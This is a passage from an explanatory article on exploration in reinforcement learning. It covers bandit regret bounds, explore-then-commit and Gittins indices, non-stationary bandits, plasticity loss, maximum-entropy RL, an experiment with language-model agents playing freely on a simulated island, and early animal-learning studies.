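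This fits the evidence that random actions are enough in many benchmark games. If an agent can already find the reward, a bonus mostly distracts it. The case for bonuses is therefore strongest where ordinary agents find no reward at all, as in the Doom maze.

### Pursuing one distant goal

An agent may be able to search without a bonus if it knows what success looks like. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal Is All You Need*, gave a simulated robot one observation of the desired final state, such as a block in its target position. The agent had no other reward, no demonstrations and no easier goals to practise on. It learned by *contrastive reinforcement learning*:

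1. Record what happens when the agent tries to reach the goal, even if it fails.
2. Train a network to tell states that really followed an action from states drawn at random from the records.
3. Use its score as an estimate of how strongly an action leads towards a state. With perfect training, the score for state s, action a and goal g would be

log [ p(g | s, a) / p(g) ],

where p(g | s, a) is the probability of later reaching g after that action, and p(g) is how common g is in the records.

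4. Train the policy to choose actions with a high score for the goal.

Before the first success, no record contains the goal, so the network can only generalise from other states. Still, the agent learned to move its arm, then to push the block, and then to pick it up, before it had ever put the block in place. It explored less once it could reach the goal reliably. Liu and colleagues said they lacked a clear theory of why this worked.

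Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) partly explain this in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*. They found that although the method has no separate exploration bonus, its learned features act as a hidden reward that favours exploring until the agent reaches the goal and returning to it afterwards. The effect did not depend on using a neural network. The method also needs someone to supply the goal state. That is easy for a task such as moving a block on a table, but nobody can do it for a discovery that has not yet been made.

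### Thirteen agents on an island

A language model starts with a lot of knowledge about what might be worth trying. In *Is this machine playing?*, an MIT study, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) tested what such an agent does without a task. They put 13 separate agents, all running Claude Opus 4.7, on copies of a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Each agent ran for 30 hours, receiving text descriptions of the island and sending commands such as "jump" and "throw".

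The island and the agent's conversation were reset every hour, but the agent kept its notes. The model's weights never changed, so the agent could retain what it learned only in those notes. The agents had no assigned goal, but a file described them as curious and easily bored. Cloos and colleagues also ran five agents without this description, but the skill tests below used only the 13 that had it.

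The agents climbed, built towers, laid out patterns and invented versions of bowling and basketball. They also ran experiments, and six of them discovered that a block thrown in mid-jump goes much higher, which the island's designers had not known.

Cloos and colleagues tested what the 13 agents had learned by giving them and 13 newcomers four one-hour tasks. Eight experienced agents and two newcomers built more than two five-block towers. The experienced agents also got an average of 10.3 objects onto the island's highest point, while the newcomers averaged 3.5. But the two groups did about equally well at building a single tall tower, and two experienced agents did worse than every newcomer.

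The notes partly explain both results. Two towers use up nearly all the cubes, but a hard throw of the rock creates more. When the researchers erased this technique from one agent's notes, its average fell from six towers to two, and its other scores did not change. Another agent had wrongly written that placing blocks was unreliable and that it should throw them instead. Erasing that note significantly improved its score for the tall tower. An agent that stops testing a mistaken belief resembles the greedy gambler who never returns to machine B.

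The experiment shows that a pretrained model can gather useful knowledge without a task reward or a numerical bonus. The comparison group had no experience of the island, so the experiment can't establish whether play is better than other ways of spending 30 hours. In Infobae's *MIT descubre que los agentes de IA sin tareas asignadas comienzan a jugar en su mundo simulado* (2026), the cognitive scientist Eunice Yiu calls the behaviour striking but says more evidence is needed about the processes behind it.

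### What happens to a bonus after the first reward

A bonus based on counts or random network distillation shrinks as states become familiar, so once the agent has found a task reward, that reward gradually becomes its main incentive. Without a task reward, the agent can lose what it has learned. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on the first level of Super Mario Bros. and then on the third, with curiosity as its only reward. On the third level, it met an obstacle it could not pass and the bonus ran out, which they compare to boredom. Its average distance fell from 319 to 97.5.

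Other bonuses persist as the agent gains experience. An agent rewarded for prediction errors keeps earning a bonus from watching a television with unpredictable images, and one rewarded for high state entropy keeps visiting every room even after it has found the best one. Agent57's within-episode bonus resets every episode, but the bandit that selects its policies can switch to one that ignores novelty.

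Even a fading bonus can distract an agent for a long time. The agent that Burda and colleagues trained on Montezuma's Revenge often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates after it had collected all the rewards it could reliably get. They suggest that these dangerous moments keep earning a bonus because they are hard to reach and so stay rare in the agent's experience.

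## Once a good action is found, should exploration stop?

An agent that never stops exploring keeps trying worse actions to gain information it no longer needs, but one that stops too early may be stuck with a poor action forever. If the world does not change, what the agent learns about each action, or arm, stays true. For this setting, the statistician Herbert Robbins proposed a compromise for two arms in 1952. The National Academy of Sciences' *Herbert Robbins* (2024) describes a rule in which the agent plays the arm with the higher average reward so far, except at a sparse set of prearranged times, when it must play the arm it has tried less.

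*Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules* (Lai and Robbins, 1985) gives a version with no random choices, in which each arm has its own list of check times. For example, the agent could play A at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, play B one step after each of these, and play the leader at all other times. A then gets 100 checks in 10,000 steps and 1,000 in a million. Both averages settle at their true values because the checks never end, and the average loss per step shrinks to zero as the checks become rarer.

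The best spacing depends on the gap between the arms, which the agent doesn't know. A thousand checks waste reward if the gap is wide, but may be too few if it is narrow. Lai and Robbins therefore asked how few checks a good rule can make.

### How many checks are unavoidable

For arms that pay 0 or 1, the answer depends on how hard it is to tell an average of p from an average of q. The measure of this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

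d(p, q) = p ln(p / q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − q)).

If the best arm pays μ* on average and a worse one pays p, then over a long run of T steps the agent must try the worse arm at least about ln T / d(p, μ*) times. With two arms, regret is therefore at least about

(μ* − p) × ln T / d(p, μ*).

This *Lai–Robbins bound* applies to every rule whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T, even T^0.01, whatever the arms' reward distributions. The condition is needed to exclude rules such as always playing B, which has no regret when B is better but linear regret when A is better.

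For the machines that pay 0.5 and 0.6, d is about 0.0204. The agent must try A about 49 ln T times, and its regret is about 4.9 ln T. The table compares this with epsilon-greedy's regret from continued exploration, leaving out anything it loses before it ranks the machines correctly.

| Steps | Tries of A, Lai–Robbins | Regret, Lai–Robbins | Tries of A, epsilon 0.1 | Regret, epsilon 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
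| 10,000 | 451 | 45 | 500 | 50 |
| 1,000,000 | 677 | 68 | 50,000 | 5,000 |

At 10,000 steps they differ little. Over the next 990,000 steps, an agent that follows the bound tries A only 226 more times, or about once every 4,400 steps.

The proof compares two worlds. In the first, A succeeds with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.6. In the second, B is unchanged but A succeeds with probability slightly above 0.6, so A is the better arm. The agent can tell these worlds apart only by playing A. A success followed by a failure has probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in the first world and about 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 in the second, so each such pair is about 4% less likely in the second world. After 451 tries of A, about half of them successes, the results are about 10,000 times less likely in the second world than in the first.

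Suppose the agent permanently stopped trying A after a record like that. In the second world, very roughly one run in 10,000 would produce such a record by bad luck, and the agent would then choose the wrong arm on every later step. Over 10,000 steps, this adds about one wrong choice to the average run, which is harmless. Over a billion steps, it adds 100,000, and the number grows in proportion to the length of the run. To prevent this, the agent needs about 113 more tries of A each time the run becomes ten times longer. An agent that must do well in every possible world therefore has to keep checking, but less and less often.

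Lai and Robbins also constructed rules that reach the bound. The agent takes the other arms in turn, compares each one's upper confidence bound with the leader's average, and plays that arm only if its bound is at least as high. UCB1 is a simpler relative of these rules, but its guaranteed upper limit is about 16 times the Lai–Robbins figure in this example.

### Why short runs look different

The bound is asymptotic, so it describes how regret grows in very long runs and sets no firm minimum for a run of a given length. At 100 steps, the formula gives a regret of about 23, but the largest possible loss is only 10, from playing A every time. The formula exceeds the largest possible loss until about step 275. The figures of 45 and 68 are therefore guides to how regret grows, and a good agent may lose less.

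Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, divide a run into three phases. At first the agent can't tell the arms apart and plays them about equally, so regret grows almost linearly. In the second phase, differences between the arms begin to show. Regret grows logarithmically only in the last phase, when the agent mostly confirms what it already knows. With many arms, a real application may end before this phase begins. In a simulation with six arms that paid between 0.005 and 0.05, Thompson sampling's regret stayed far below the supposed lower bound, which it would reach only in an extremely long run.

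In *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, Balsubramani (2026) ran standard bandit algorithms on real data, including movie ratings. The algorithms that reach the bound in the long run stayed below it at every run length tested. Continued checking may therefore sacrifice less reward in practice than the formula suggests.

### Exploring first, then committing

A company choosing between two page layouts often uses a simpler method, showing both for a while and then using the better performer for the rest of the month. Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, calculated how much reward this loses. In their model, two arms give normally distributed rewards with a variance of 1, and the agent knows how long the run will last. An *explore-then-commit* agent alternates between the arms until the evidence is strong enough, then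 plays one of them to the end.

In long runs, regret is about a constant times ln T / gap. The table gives the lowest constant each kind of agent can reach.

| | Best strategies | Explore-then-commit | Test of fixed length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent doesn't know the gap | 2 | 4 | None works |
| Agent knows the gap | 1/2 | 1 | 4 |

With a gap of 0.2 and 10,000 steps, ln T / gap is about 46. An agent that doesn't know the gap therefore loses about 92 units of reward with the best strategies and 184 with explore-then-commit.

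One reason for the doubling is that a committed agent can't switch arms if the chosen one then does badly. The exact factor comes from the variance of the averages. After n tries of each arm, the difference between the two averages has a variance of 2/n. An agent that never has to commit plays the leading arm most of the time, so it learns that arm's average almost exactly without extra exploration. Only the other arm's average is still uncertain, with a variance of 1/n, so the agent needs half as many tries of that arm to be equally sure.

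Knowing the gap reduces both constants to a quarter. An agent that knows the gap has to rule out only that the apparently worse arm is better by the full gap, while an agent that doesn't know it has to rule out that this arm is even slightly better. The first possibility is twice as far from the truth, and detecting a difference twice as large takes a quarter as many tries.

A test of fixed length does worst because it must be long enough for unlucky runs. A test that stops once the evidence is clear is short in most runs, which saves a factor of four in the table. If the agent doesn't know the gap, it has no sensible way to choose a fixed length in advance.

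These constants matter less in short runs. In simulations with a gap of 0.2, the explore-then-commit agent that didn't know the gap did very well at first. Other agents began to beat it only in runs much longer than 250 steps, when T × gap² was much larger than 10. The penalty can also be smaller with more arms. With ten arms, nine of them equally bad, a good explore-then-commit agent loses at most about a third more than the optimum in long runs.

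Several rounds of committing can remove the penalty altogether. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Double Explore-then-Commit*, add a second test:

1. Try both arms equally often.
2. Play the one that looks better for a long time, but not to the end.
3. Play only the rejected arm until it is clear which of the two is better.
4. Play the winner to the end.

By the third step, the agent knows the first arm's average almost exactly, so only the rejected arm's average is uncertain. This brings the constants back to 2 and 1/2. The agent has to return to an arm it has rejected, but it can do so in one block instead of spreading the checks over the whole run. That suits medical trials, where doctors often get results in batches. Jin and colleagues prove that, with two arms, a version of their method needs only a fixed number of batches however long the run is. The agent uses the length of the run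 to decide how thorough the second test must be, so if it didn't know the length, it would have to return to the rejected arm repeatedly.

### When the agent knows how good the best arm is

Suppose the gambler knows that one machine pays 0.6 on average and the other 0.5, but not which is which. *Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits* (Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet, 2013) gives a simple rule. The gambler tries both machines, then plays the one with the higher average as long as that average is above 0.55, halfway between the two known values. If neither average is above 0.55, the gambler plays each machine once more and compares again. A gambler playing the worse machine will see its average fall towards 0.5 and go back to the better one.

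With this rule, expected regret never exceeds

gap + 16 / gap,

however long the run. That is about 160 in the example, and a sharper inequality for payouts between 0 and 1 lowers it to about 40. Since the total is finite, the gambler eventually stops playing A altogether. The Lai–Robbins argument doesn't apply because the gambler already knows that no machine pays more than 0.6, which rules out the second world in the proof.

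Bubeck and colleagues extend the result to many arms and to an agent that knows the best value but has only a lower bound on the gap. Garivier and colleagues, in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, prove that knowing the best value alone is enough to keep regret bounded, correcting Bubeck and colleagues' argument that regret must grow logarithmically in that case. Their guarantee is much looser, at about 1,850 in the example. Knowing only the gap is not enough, because a gambler whose machine pays a steady 0.5 can't tell from that machine whether the other pays 0.4 or 0.6.

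Many tasks have a known maximum reward. The combination lock never gives a reward above 1, so if the same actions always have the same results, an agent that has opened it once has nothing better to find.

### When later rewards count for less

An agent that discounts the future may also have good reason to stop. If it settles on an arm whose average reward is 0.1 per step below the best arm's, and its discount factor is 0.9 per step, its total discounted loss from then on is only 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1.

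The best rule for a bandit with discounted rewards is to play the arm with the highest *Gittins index*. To define an arm's index, suppose the agent can play that arm for as long as it likes and then switch for good to a fixed payment per step. The index is the payment at which the agent would be just as happy to switch immediately. Each index depends only on that arm's record, so the agent can do one small calculation per arm instead of a calculation that grows exponentially with the number of arms. Like a UCB1 score, the index includes a bonus for what the agent might still learn, but this bonus depends on how much the agent values future rewards.

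Even this optimal agent can settle on the worse machine for ever. Suppose the agent knows that machine A pays 0.5 on average, while B's average is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The discount factor is 0.9. The agent starts with B, because B's expected payout is also 0.5 and B may turn out to be better. If B fails twice, its expected payout falls to 0.25, so trying it again would mean losing 0.25 in expected immediate reward. The chance that B is better than A is now one in eight. Even if one more try revealed B's true average, that knowledge would add only about 0.14 to the agent's expected discounted future reward, so the agent gives up on B for good.

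If B's true success rate is 0.6, this happens in at least 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of runs. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent persists longer, but it still gives up after at most four initial failures, which occur in about 2.6% of runs.

Rothschild discovered this effect in 1974 while studying a seller who experiments with a few possible prices. Keskin and Zeevi (2017) say in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* that the name *incomplete learning* comes from that work. Brezzi and Lai (2000) showed in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation* that discounting leads to it in a general class of bandit problems. But Easley and Kiefer (1988) found in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* that learning the full truth is optimal in some discounted problems and not in others.

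The greedy gambler and the Gittins agent can both settle on an inferior action, but only the Gittins agent has weighed the reward it could lose by doing so. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on why the agent discounts future reward. A shop that may close next year has a real reason to care less about later sales. But designers of reinforcement learning systems often discount mainly to make learning more stable, which does not justify settling early. The discount factor can also rise over time, making the agent more patient. Approximate Gittins indices then reach the Lai–Robbins bound, including its constant.

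### When a good arm is enough

Sometimes the best arm is barely better than the next one. Suppose three arms have average rewards of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.50, and the run lasts 10,000 steps. By the Lai–Robbins formula, the agent needs only about 18 tries to rule out the worst arm, but about 17,000 to rule out the second-best, which is more than the whole run. The formula is unreliable at this run length, but it shows how much harder it is to rule out the second-best arm. An agent that settles for 0.89 after a short test loses at most about 100 in reward over the rest of the run, roughly 1% of what is available.

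In *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, Russo and Van Roy (2018) use *satisficing* to mean aiming for a nearly optimal action that takes less information to find than the best one. They note that UCB methods and Thompson sampling can do poorly when the best action takes much more information to identify, because both keep trying to find it. For example, UCB1 tries every arm once before it repeats any, so with 10,000 arms and 10,000 steps it never uses what it learns.

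Russo and Van Roy's satisficing Thompson sampling aims for a good enough action rather than the best one. They show that its advantage over ordinary Thompson sampling can be arbitrarily large, including in problems with infinitely many arms. Bayati and colleagues' greedy agent benefits from a similar compromise by ignoring most of the arms from the start.

How much reward the designer should give up to explore depends on how long the agent will use the action it settles on. If that action earns 0.01 less per step than the best one, the agent loses 100 over 10,000 steps but a million over 100 million steps. Over the longer run, extra tries would be well worth the reward given up to make them.

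### When only the final choice counts

In a *best-arm identification* problem, rewards during the test don't matter. For example, an engineer comparing settings for a machine-learning program wants the best final setting and doesn't mind if most trial runs perform badly. The engineer can fix the acceptable chance of error and make the test as short as possible, or fix the test's length and minimize the chance of error.

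With an acceptable error chance of δ, two arms and normally distributed rewards with a variance of 1, the best procedure needs about

(8 / gap²) × ln(1 / δ)

tries in total when δ is small. For an error chance of 5%, that is about 96 tries with a gap of 0.5 and 2,400 with a gap of 0.1. In this setting the agent should try both arms equally often, since it has no reason to favour the leader. When the test is over, the agent makes its choice and further exploration has no purpose.

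An agent that minimises regret is badly suited to this task. In the example with payouts of 0.5 and 0.6, it would try A only about 451 times in 10,000. Trying each machine 5,000 times would leave much less doubt about which is better. Developers who train an agent in a simulator and then freeze its policy are closer to the engineer's position than to the gambler's, because they lose only computing time when the agent earns poor rewards during training.

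### What Q-learning needs

In a problem with many states, the agent has to check its actions in every state. Q-learning is certain to reach optimal behaviour in the long run if its updates shrink at a suitable rate and its exploration is *greedy in the limit with infinite exploration*, which combines two conditions:

- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- The probability that it takes the action with the highest Q-value approaches 1.

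The first condition lets the Q-values converge to their correct values, and the second makes the agent act on them. Epsilon-greedy with a constant epsilon meets the first but not the second, so its Q-values become correct while its behaviour stays partly random. A purely greedy agent meets the second but may fail the first.

An agent can keep exploring while acting randomly less and less often by setting epsilon, the probability of a random action, to 1/n on its nth visit to a state. Epsilon then falls towards zero, but the expected number of random actions in that state, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit. With 1/n² instead, the expected number is only about 1.6 over an infinite run, and the agent may never correct an early mistake. A schedule that reduces epsilon to zero after a fixed number of steps carries the same risk. Randomness is not essential, since Even-Dar and Mansour's incremental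 Q-learning converges to optimal behaviour without it.

Convergence in the limit can still be very slow. With epsilon at 1/n, an agent makes only about 14 random choices in its first million visits to a state. If the state has two actions, each gets about seven of those choices, whereas the Lai–Robbins formula gives 677 tries of the worse machine in the gambler's example. An agent that starts with a false belief could keep it for most of any practical run. A slower schedule such as 1/√n gives about 2,000 random choices over the same period, but it wastes more of them if the agent was right from the start.

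The first condition also requires that the agent can always get back to every state, which is impossible if some actions are fatal.

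## Does a changing world require exploration that never ends?

An agent that follows the Lai–Robbins bound tries the worse machine less and less often, which is safe only if the payouts stay fixed. If two machines pay 0.5 and 0.6, the agent tries the worse one about once every 200 steps at step 10,000, and about once every 20,000 steps at step one million.

Suppose A then starts yielding 0.7. On this schedule, the agent takes about 2,300 steps to try A ten more times if the change comes at step 10,000, but about 226,000 steps if it comes at step one million. It loses 0.1 on nearly every step in the meantime. After the later change, the agent therefore loses about 23,000 in reward before it has ten new results from A, while its regret over the whole first million steps was about 68.

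The agent would notice a fall in B's reward much sooner, because it plays B on nearly every step. It needs exploration only to detect changes in the rewards of actions it is not using. If those actions can only get worse, or if the agent can see what reward they would have given, as an investor can with share prices, it can stop exploring until the reward from its own action falls.

### Why very low regret becomes a weakness

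*On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) proves that every rule with very low regret in a fixed world has this weakness. If an agent at the Lai–Robbins rate spread its 677 tries of A evenly over a million steps, a period of 15,000 steps would contain about ten. If A's success rate rose to 0.7 during one such period, those ten tries would bring about seven successes instead of five. An unchanged A does at least that well about one time in six, so the agent would have little reason to react, and it would lose up to 0.1 × 15,000 = 1,500 successes. Uneven spacing would leave some periods with even fewer tries.

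The general argument has the same form. If an agent's regret in the fixed world is R, the number of times it tries the worse arm is proportional to R. Some period with a length proportional to T / R must then contain too few tries to reveal a change. If the worse arm becomes the best one during that period, regret is at least

C × T / R,

where C depends on the arms' payouts. If R is proportional to ln T, regret after a change is at least of order T / ln T, which is almost linear. The two regrets multiply to at least C × T, so one of them must be at least √(C × T). This applies to deterministic and randomised rules alike.

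A fixed schedule of checks shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the agent needs about 100 new tries to be confident that A has improved to 0.7. If it checks A every 100 steps, it makes 10,000 checks in a million steps and loses 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000 in reward. When A improves, the agent takes 100 × 100 = 10,000 steps to notice, which loses another 1,000. Checking twice as often would double the first loss and halve the second, so the total is lowest when the two are equal. For a run of T steps, the best interval between checks is therefore √(T / 100) steps, and both losses then grow as √T.

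### Forgetting old results

An agent that never stops exploring can still be slow to notice a change if it gives old results as much weight as new ones. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (Mendelson and Tadmor, 2025) shows this with one machine that always pays 0.5 and another that pays 0 in the first half of the run and 1 in the second. An epsilon-greedy agent prefers the first machine until it has seen as many 1s as 0s from the second. It makes random choices at the same rate in both halves, so there is about an even chance that it never sees enough 1s to switch. Raising epsilon doesn't help, because the agent then collects more 0s too. Whatever epsilon is, worst-case regret over T steps is at least T / 8, or 1,250 in 10,000 steps.

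Old results can also keep an agent on an action that has become worse. If an arm gives an average reward of 0.9 for 2,000 steps and 0.4 afterward, its lifetime average takes another 8,000 steps to fall to 0.5. In a simulation by Garivier and Moulines, UCB1 reacted very quickly when a little-tried arm improved from 0.4 to 0.9. When that arm fell back to 0.4 after 2,000 steps, UCB1 took a very long time to return to the arm that was now better.

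Garivier and Moulines analyse two versions of UCB that discount or discard old results. *Discounted UCB* gives a result from s steps ago the weight γˢ, with γ slightly below 1. *Sliding-window UCB* uses only the results from the last w steps. As an arm's old tries lose weight or drop out of the window, its bonus grows until the agent tries it again. Both rules therefore keep exploring for as long as they run, without random choices.

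If the designer knows that N changes will occur in T steps, a good window for rewards between 0 and 1 is

w = 2 √(T ln T / N),

or about 3,700 steps for four changes in a million. Regret then grows roughly as √(N T ln T), which is close to the lower bound.

Tastes and prices often drift instead of jumping. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, therefore limit the total amount of change instead of the number of changes. At each step they take the largest change in any arm's average, and the sum of these changes may not exceed a budget V. An arm that rises from 0.5 to 0.7 uses 0.2 of the budget whether it does so in one jump or over a year. With K arms, the best guarantee that any rule can give grows as

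(K V)^(1/3) × T^(2/3),

apart from a factor that is logarithmic in K.

The worst case consists of many small changes. Divide the run into blocks of L steps, and in each block make one randomly chosen arm better than the rest by about 1/√L. This difference is too small for the agent to identify the better arm within L steps, so it loses about √L per block, or T/√L in total. Shorter blocks would increase the loss, but the changes add up to about T / L^(3/2), which can't exceed the budget V. If V is fixed, the blocks can't be much shorter than T^(2/3) steps, so the total loss is about T^(2/3).

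Besbes and colleagues match this rate, up to the same factor, by restarting Exp3 from scratch at regular intervals. With two arms, a million steps and a budget of 1, it restarts about every 11,000 steps. Longer intervals give less noisy estimates, but more of the data is out of date. If the budget grows in proportion to T, every rule has linear regret, so no amount of exploration can keep up with the changes.

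Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, show that UCB with regular resets, a sliding window or discounting also achieves the best possible rate when the total amount of change is limited. But Mendelson and Tadmor prove that sliding-window UCB can't improve on T^(2/3) regret in the worst case, even when the world changes at most once, while a variant of Exp3 achieves roughly √T. This doesn't contradict Garivier and Moulines's result, which assumes the gap between the arms stays fixed as the run gets longer.

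### Detecting a change and starting again

An agent that forgets on a schedule discards good data even when nothing has changed. Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, avoid this with a method called DAL, which restarts only when it finds evidence of a change:

1. Try every action in a chosen set once.
2. Let an ordinary bandit algorithm choose for a fixed number of steps, then go back to the first step.
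3. After each forced try, test whether the results for that action have changed.
4. If they have, erase all the data and start again.

One test that DAL can use divides an action's n results at every possible point k and calculates

k × d(mean of the first k, overall mean) + (n − k) × d(mean of the rest, overall mean),

where d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The detector reports a change if any of these scores passes a threshold. If A's first 5,000 results average 0.5 and the next 100 average 0.7, the score at that point is about 8, so the results are about 3,000 times more likely if A changed there than if it never did.

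DAL doesn't require the number of changes in advance, but its guarantee covers only changes large enough and far enough apart to detect. In tests on nine kinds of bandit problem, it consistently beat the other methods. Gerogiannis and colleagues also report that an error invalidates the published proof for MASTER, a prominent competing method, and that MASTER's thresholds are too strict to detect changes in runs of practical length. *DARLING* (2026) extends detection and restarting to full reinforcement learning.

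### When the best agents never stop learning

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines problems in which an agent should never stop adapting. The definition uses a *basis*, which is a set of policies, such as all those that one neural network could represent with different weights. An agent learns by switching between policies in the basis, and every agent either eventually settles on one or keeps switching forever. A problem counts as *continual reinforcement learning* if none of the best agents ever settles.

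The main example is a grid world with ten hidden versions that differ in their walls and rewards. At each step, the world has a 0.001 probability of switching to another version. A Q-learning agent that always moved its estimates a tenth of the way towards each new result earned more than one whose updates shrank to zero. Both agents used epsilon-greedy exploration with epsilon at 0.15, so the comparison shows the value of continued learning but doesn't test whether continued exploration helps.

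An agent may need to keep adapting without ever having to explore. For example, suppose a program labels pictures while the relation between pictures and labels keeps changing. It sees the correct label after every guess, so it can learn the new relation without trying different guesses.

Under this definition, whether an agent ever settles depends on the choice of basis. Sliding-window UCB never settles if the basis contains only "always play A" and "always play B". If the basis also contains sliding-window UCB, the same agent has settled from the start. Abel and colleagues reply that limits on memory and computation usually determine the basis in practice. They also prove that no general procedure can decide whether an agent will ever settle. Their definition does not specify how an agent should adapt or how much it should explore.

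### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Continued exploration is useful only if the agent can still learn from what it finds. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) show that ordinary neural networks can lose this ability. They trained networks on a long series of tasks, each of which involved telling two kinds of picture apart. The networks classified up to 88% of the test pictures correctly on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did little better than a linear model, or worse than one.

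PPO had the same problem when it controlled a simulated ant. When the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps, PPO did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. With constant friction, its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant was failing in every episode. An agent can lose plasticity even in an unchanging world, because its data also change when its behaviour does.

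Most of the units in the ant's network had become dormant. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, *continual backpropagation*, replaces the least useful units during training:

1. Rate each unit by a running average of the size of its output times the total size of its outgoing weights.
2. Every so often, pick the unit with the lowest rating, leaving out recently replaced ones.
3. Give it new random incoming weights, and set its outgoing weights to zero so that it does not disturb what the network has learned.

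In one experiment, continual backpropagation replaced one unit in a 512-unit layer about every 200 updates. PPO with continual backpropagation and a small penalty on large weights kept improving on the constant-friction task throughout the 50 million steps.

Dohare and colleagues conclude that sustained learning requires a random component, but their results are less clear-cut. A penalty on large weights, which involves no randomness, also preserved plasticity in the picture tasks and largely preserved it in the ant task with changing friction. With constant friction, the penalty alone worked less well. The random component is in the network's weights, not in the choice of actions.

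Later results are mixed. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) finds that networks can stay plastic if the world changes gradually, and suggests that abrupt task changes have made plasticity loss look worse than it often is. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) reports that continual backpropagation generally failed to improve on its base algorithm in simulated robot tasks, where the main difficulty seemed to be keeping learned behaviour stable. But *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that regularly resetting the network helped on harder control tasks, and that the relative advantage grew as observations got noisier.

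Researchers also disagree about remedies. Dohare and colleagues found that normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network within a standard range, made plasticity loss worse. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) finds that normalisation helps prevent it. Normalisation can't separate units that have already become exact copies of each other, according to the same paper, but added noise can. The precise cause of plasticity loss is still unknown, according to *AltNet* (2025).

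### Keeping some randomness for later

An agent can also prepare for change by learning several ways of doing a task. *Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning* encourages this by rewarding randomness as well as success. The agent maximises the expected value of

Σ [ r(s, a) + α × H(π(·|s)) ],

where r is the reward, H is the policy entropy in state s, here with natural logarithms, and the *temperature* α sets the weight of the entropy. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, describe the aim as succeeding at the task while acting as randomly as possible. As α approaches zero, the agent goes back to maximising reward alone.

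In a bandit, the best policy for this objective chooses each arm with probability proportional to exp(average reward / α). With α at 0.1, an agent with exact estimates of the average rewards, 0.5 for machine A and 0.6 for machine B, still plays A 27% of the time. Its randomness depends on the rewards, not on how much it has left to learn.

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that this randomness protects against some changes. Suppose an adversary sees the policy and then picks the worst reward function from a limited set. With α at 1, the adversary's choice is

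new reward = r(s, a) − ln π(a|s).

The second term, −ln π(a|s), is smallest for the actions that the policy takes most often, so those actions become less attractive relative to the others. The average of this term over the policy's choices is the policy entropy. The agent's worst-case reward is therefore the original reward plus the entropy, which is what it was trained to maximise.

A second theorem covers changes in the effects of actions. It gives only a lower bound on the worst-case reward, and the agent must train on a more pessimistic version of the reward, which can be hard to calculate. The theorem covers a wider range of changes when the policy has more entropy.

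Eysenbach and Levine trained simulated robots to push a puck to a goal, then put a barrier in the way. A deterministic policy almost always hit the barrier, while the maximum-entropy policy often went around it. The two policies came from different learning algorithms, so randomness may not explain the whole difference. In a more controlled comparison, Eysenbach and Levine varied only the entropy weight and moved the puck in the middle of an episode. Only the policy with the largest weight could handle large displacements. None of these policies was learning during the tests, so the ones that succeeded did so without exploration, because some of the behaviour they already had still worked.

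### What the randomness costs

When one action is clearly best, an agent that keeps its randomness gives up expected reward on every step. With α at 0.1, the agent that plays A 27% of the time loses about 27,000 in reward over a million steps. The fixed schedule of checks loses about 2,000, even if A improves once during the run. The loss can be worse in a long task with only one right action at each step, because a single random mistake can spoil the whole attempt. *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Taricco, 2026) lists slower exploitation as the main risk of entropy bonuses in ordinary online reinforcement learning.

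An agent must act less randomly where mistakes bring large penalties. Eysenbach and Levine tested this with an agent that had to pass penalized regions early on its way to a goal. The maximum-entropy policy had low entropy near those regions and higher entropy later, and it often got around a new obstacle in the second half of the route. Adding the same amount of noise everywhere to a deterministic policy could also get the agent around the obstacle, but the noise made it enter the penalized regions.

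The agent becomes more careful because the probability of an action falls exponentially with its disadvantage. With α at 0.1, an agent choosing between two actions takes the worse one 27% of the time if its Q-value is lower by 0.1, and still takes it about once in 22,000 choices if its Q-value is lower by 1. This care depends on accurate Q-values. An agent that has not yet learned how harmful an action is will take it as often as a harmless action with the same estimated value.

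## What do animals and people do before and after they succeed?

In experiments that the psychologist Edward Thorndike published in 1911, a cat in a cage scrambled about and clawed at the wall and roof until one of its movements happened to open a door to food. Over repeated trials, the cat escaped faster and its movements became more predictable. Food could strengthen the right movement only after the cat had made it, so the cat had to vary its behaviour before it could learn from the reward. B. F. Skinner later used this principle in a training method called *shaping*, in which the trainer rewards the attempts closest to the target behaviour and gradually raises the standard.

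Thorndike's cat seems to have explored until it succeeded and then mostly stopped. Later experiments show that animals keep varying even well-learned behaviour, and that some can learn from this variation.

### Variation when reward stops

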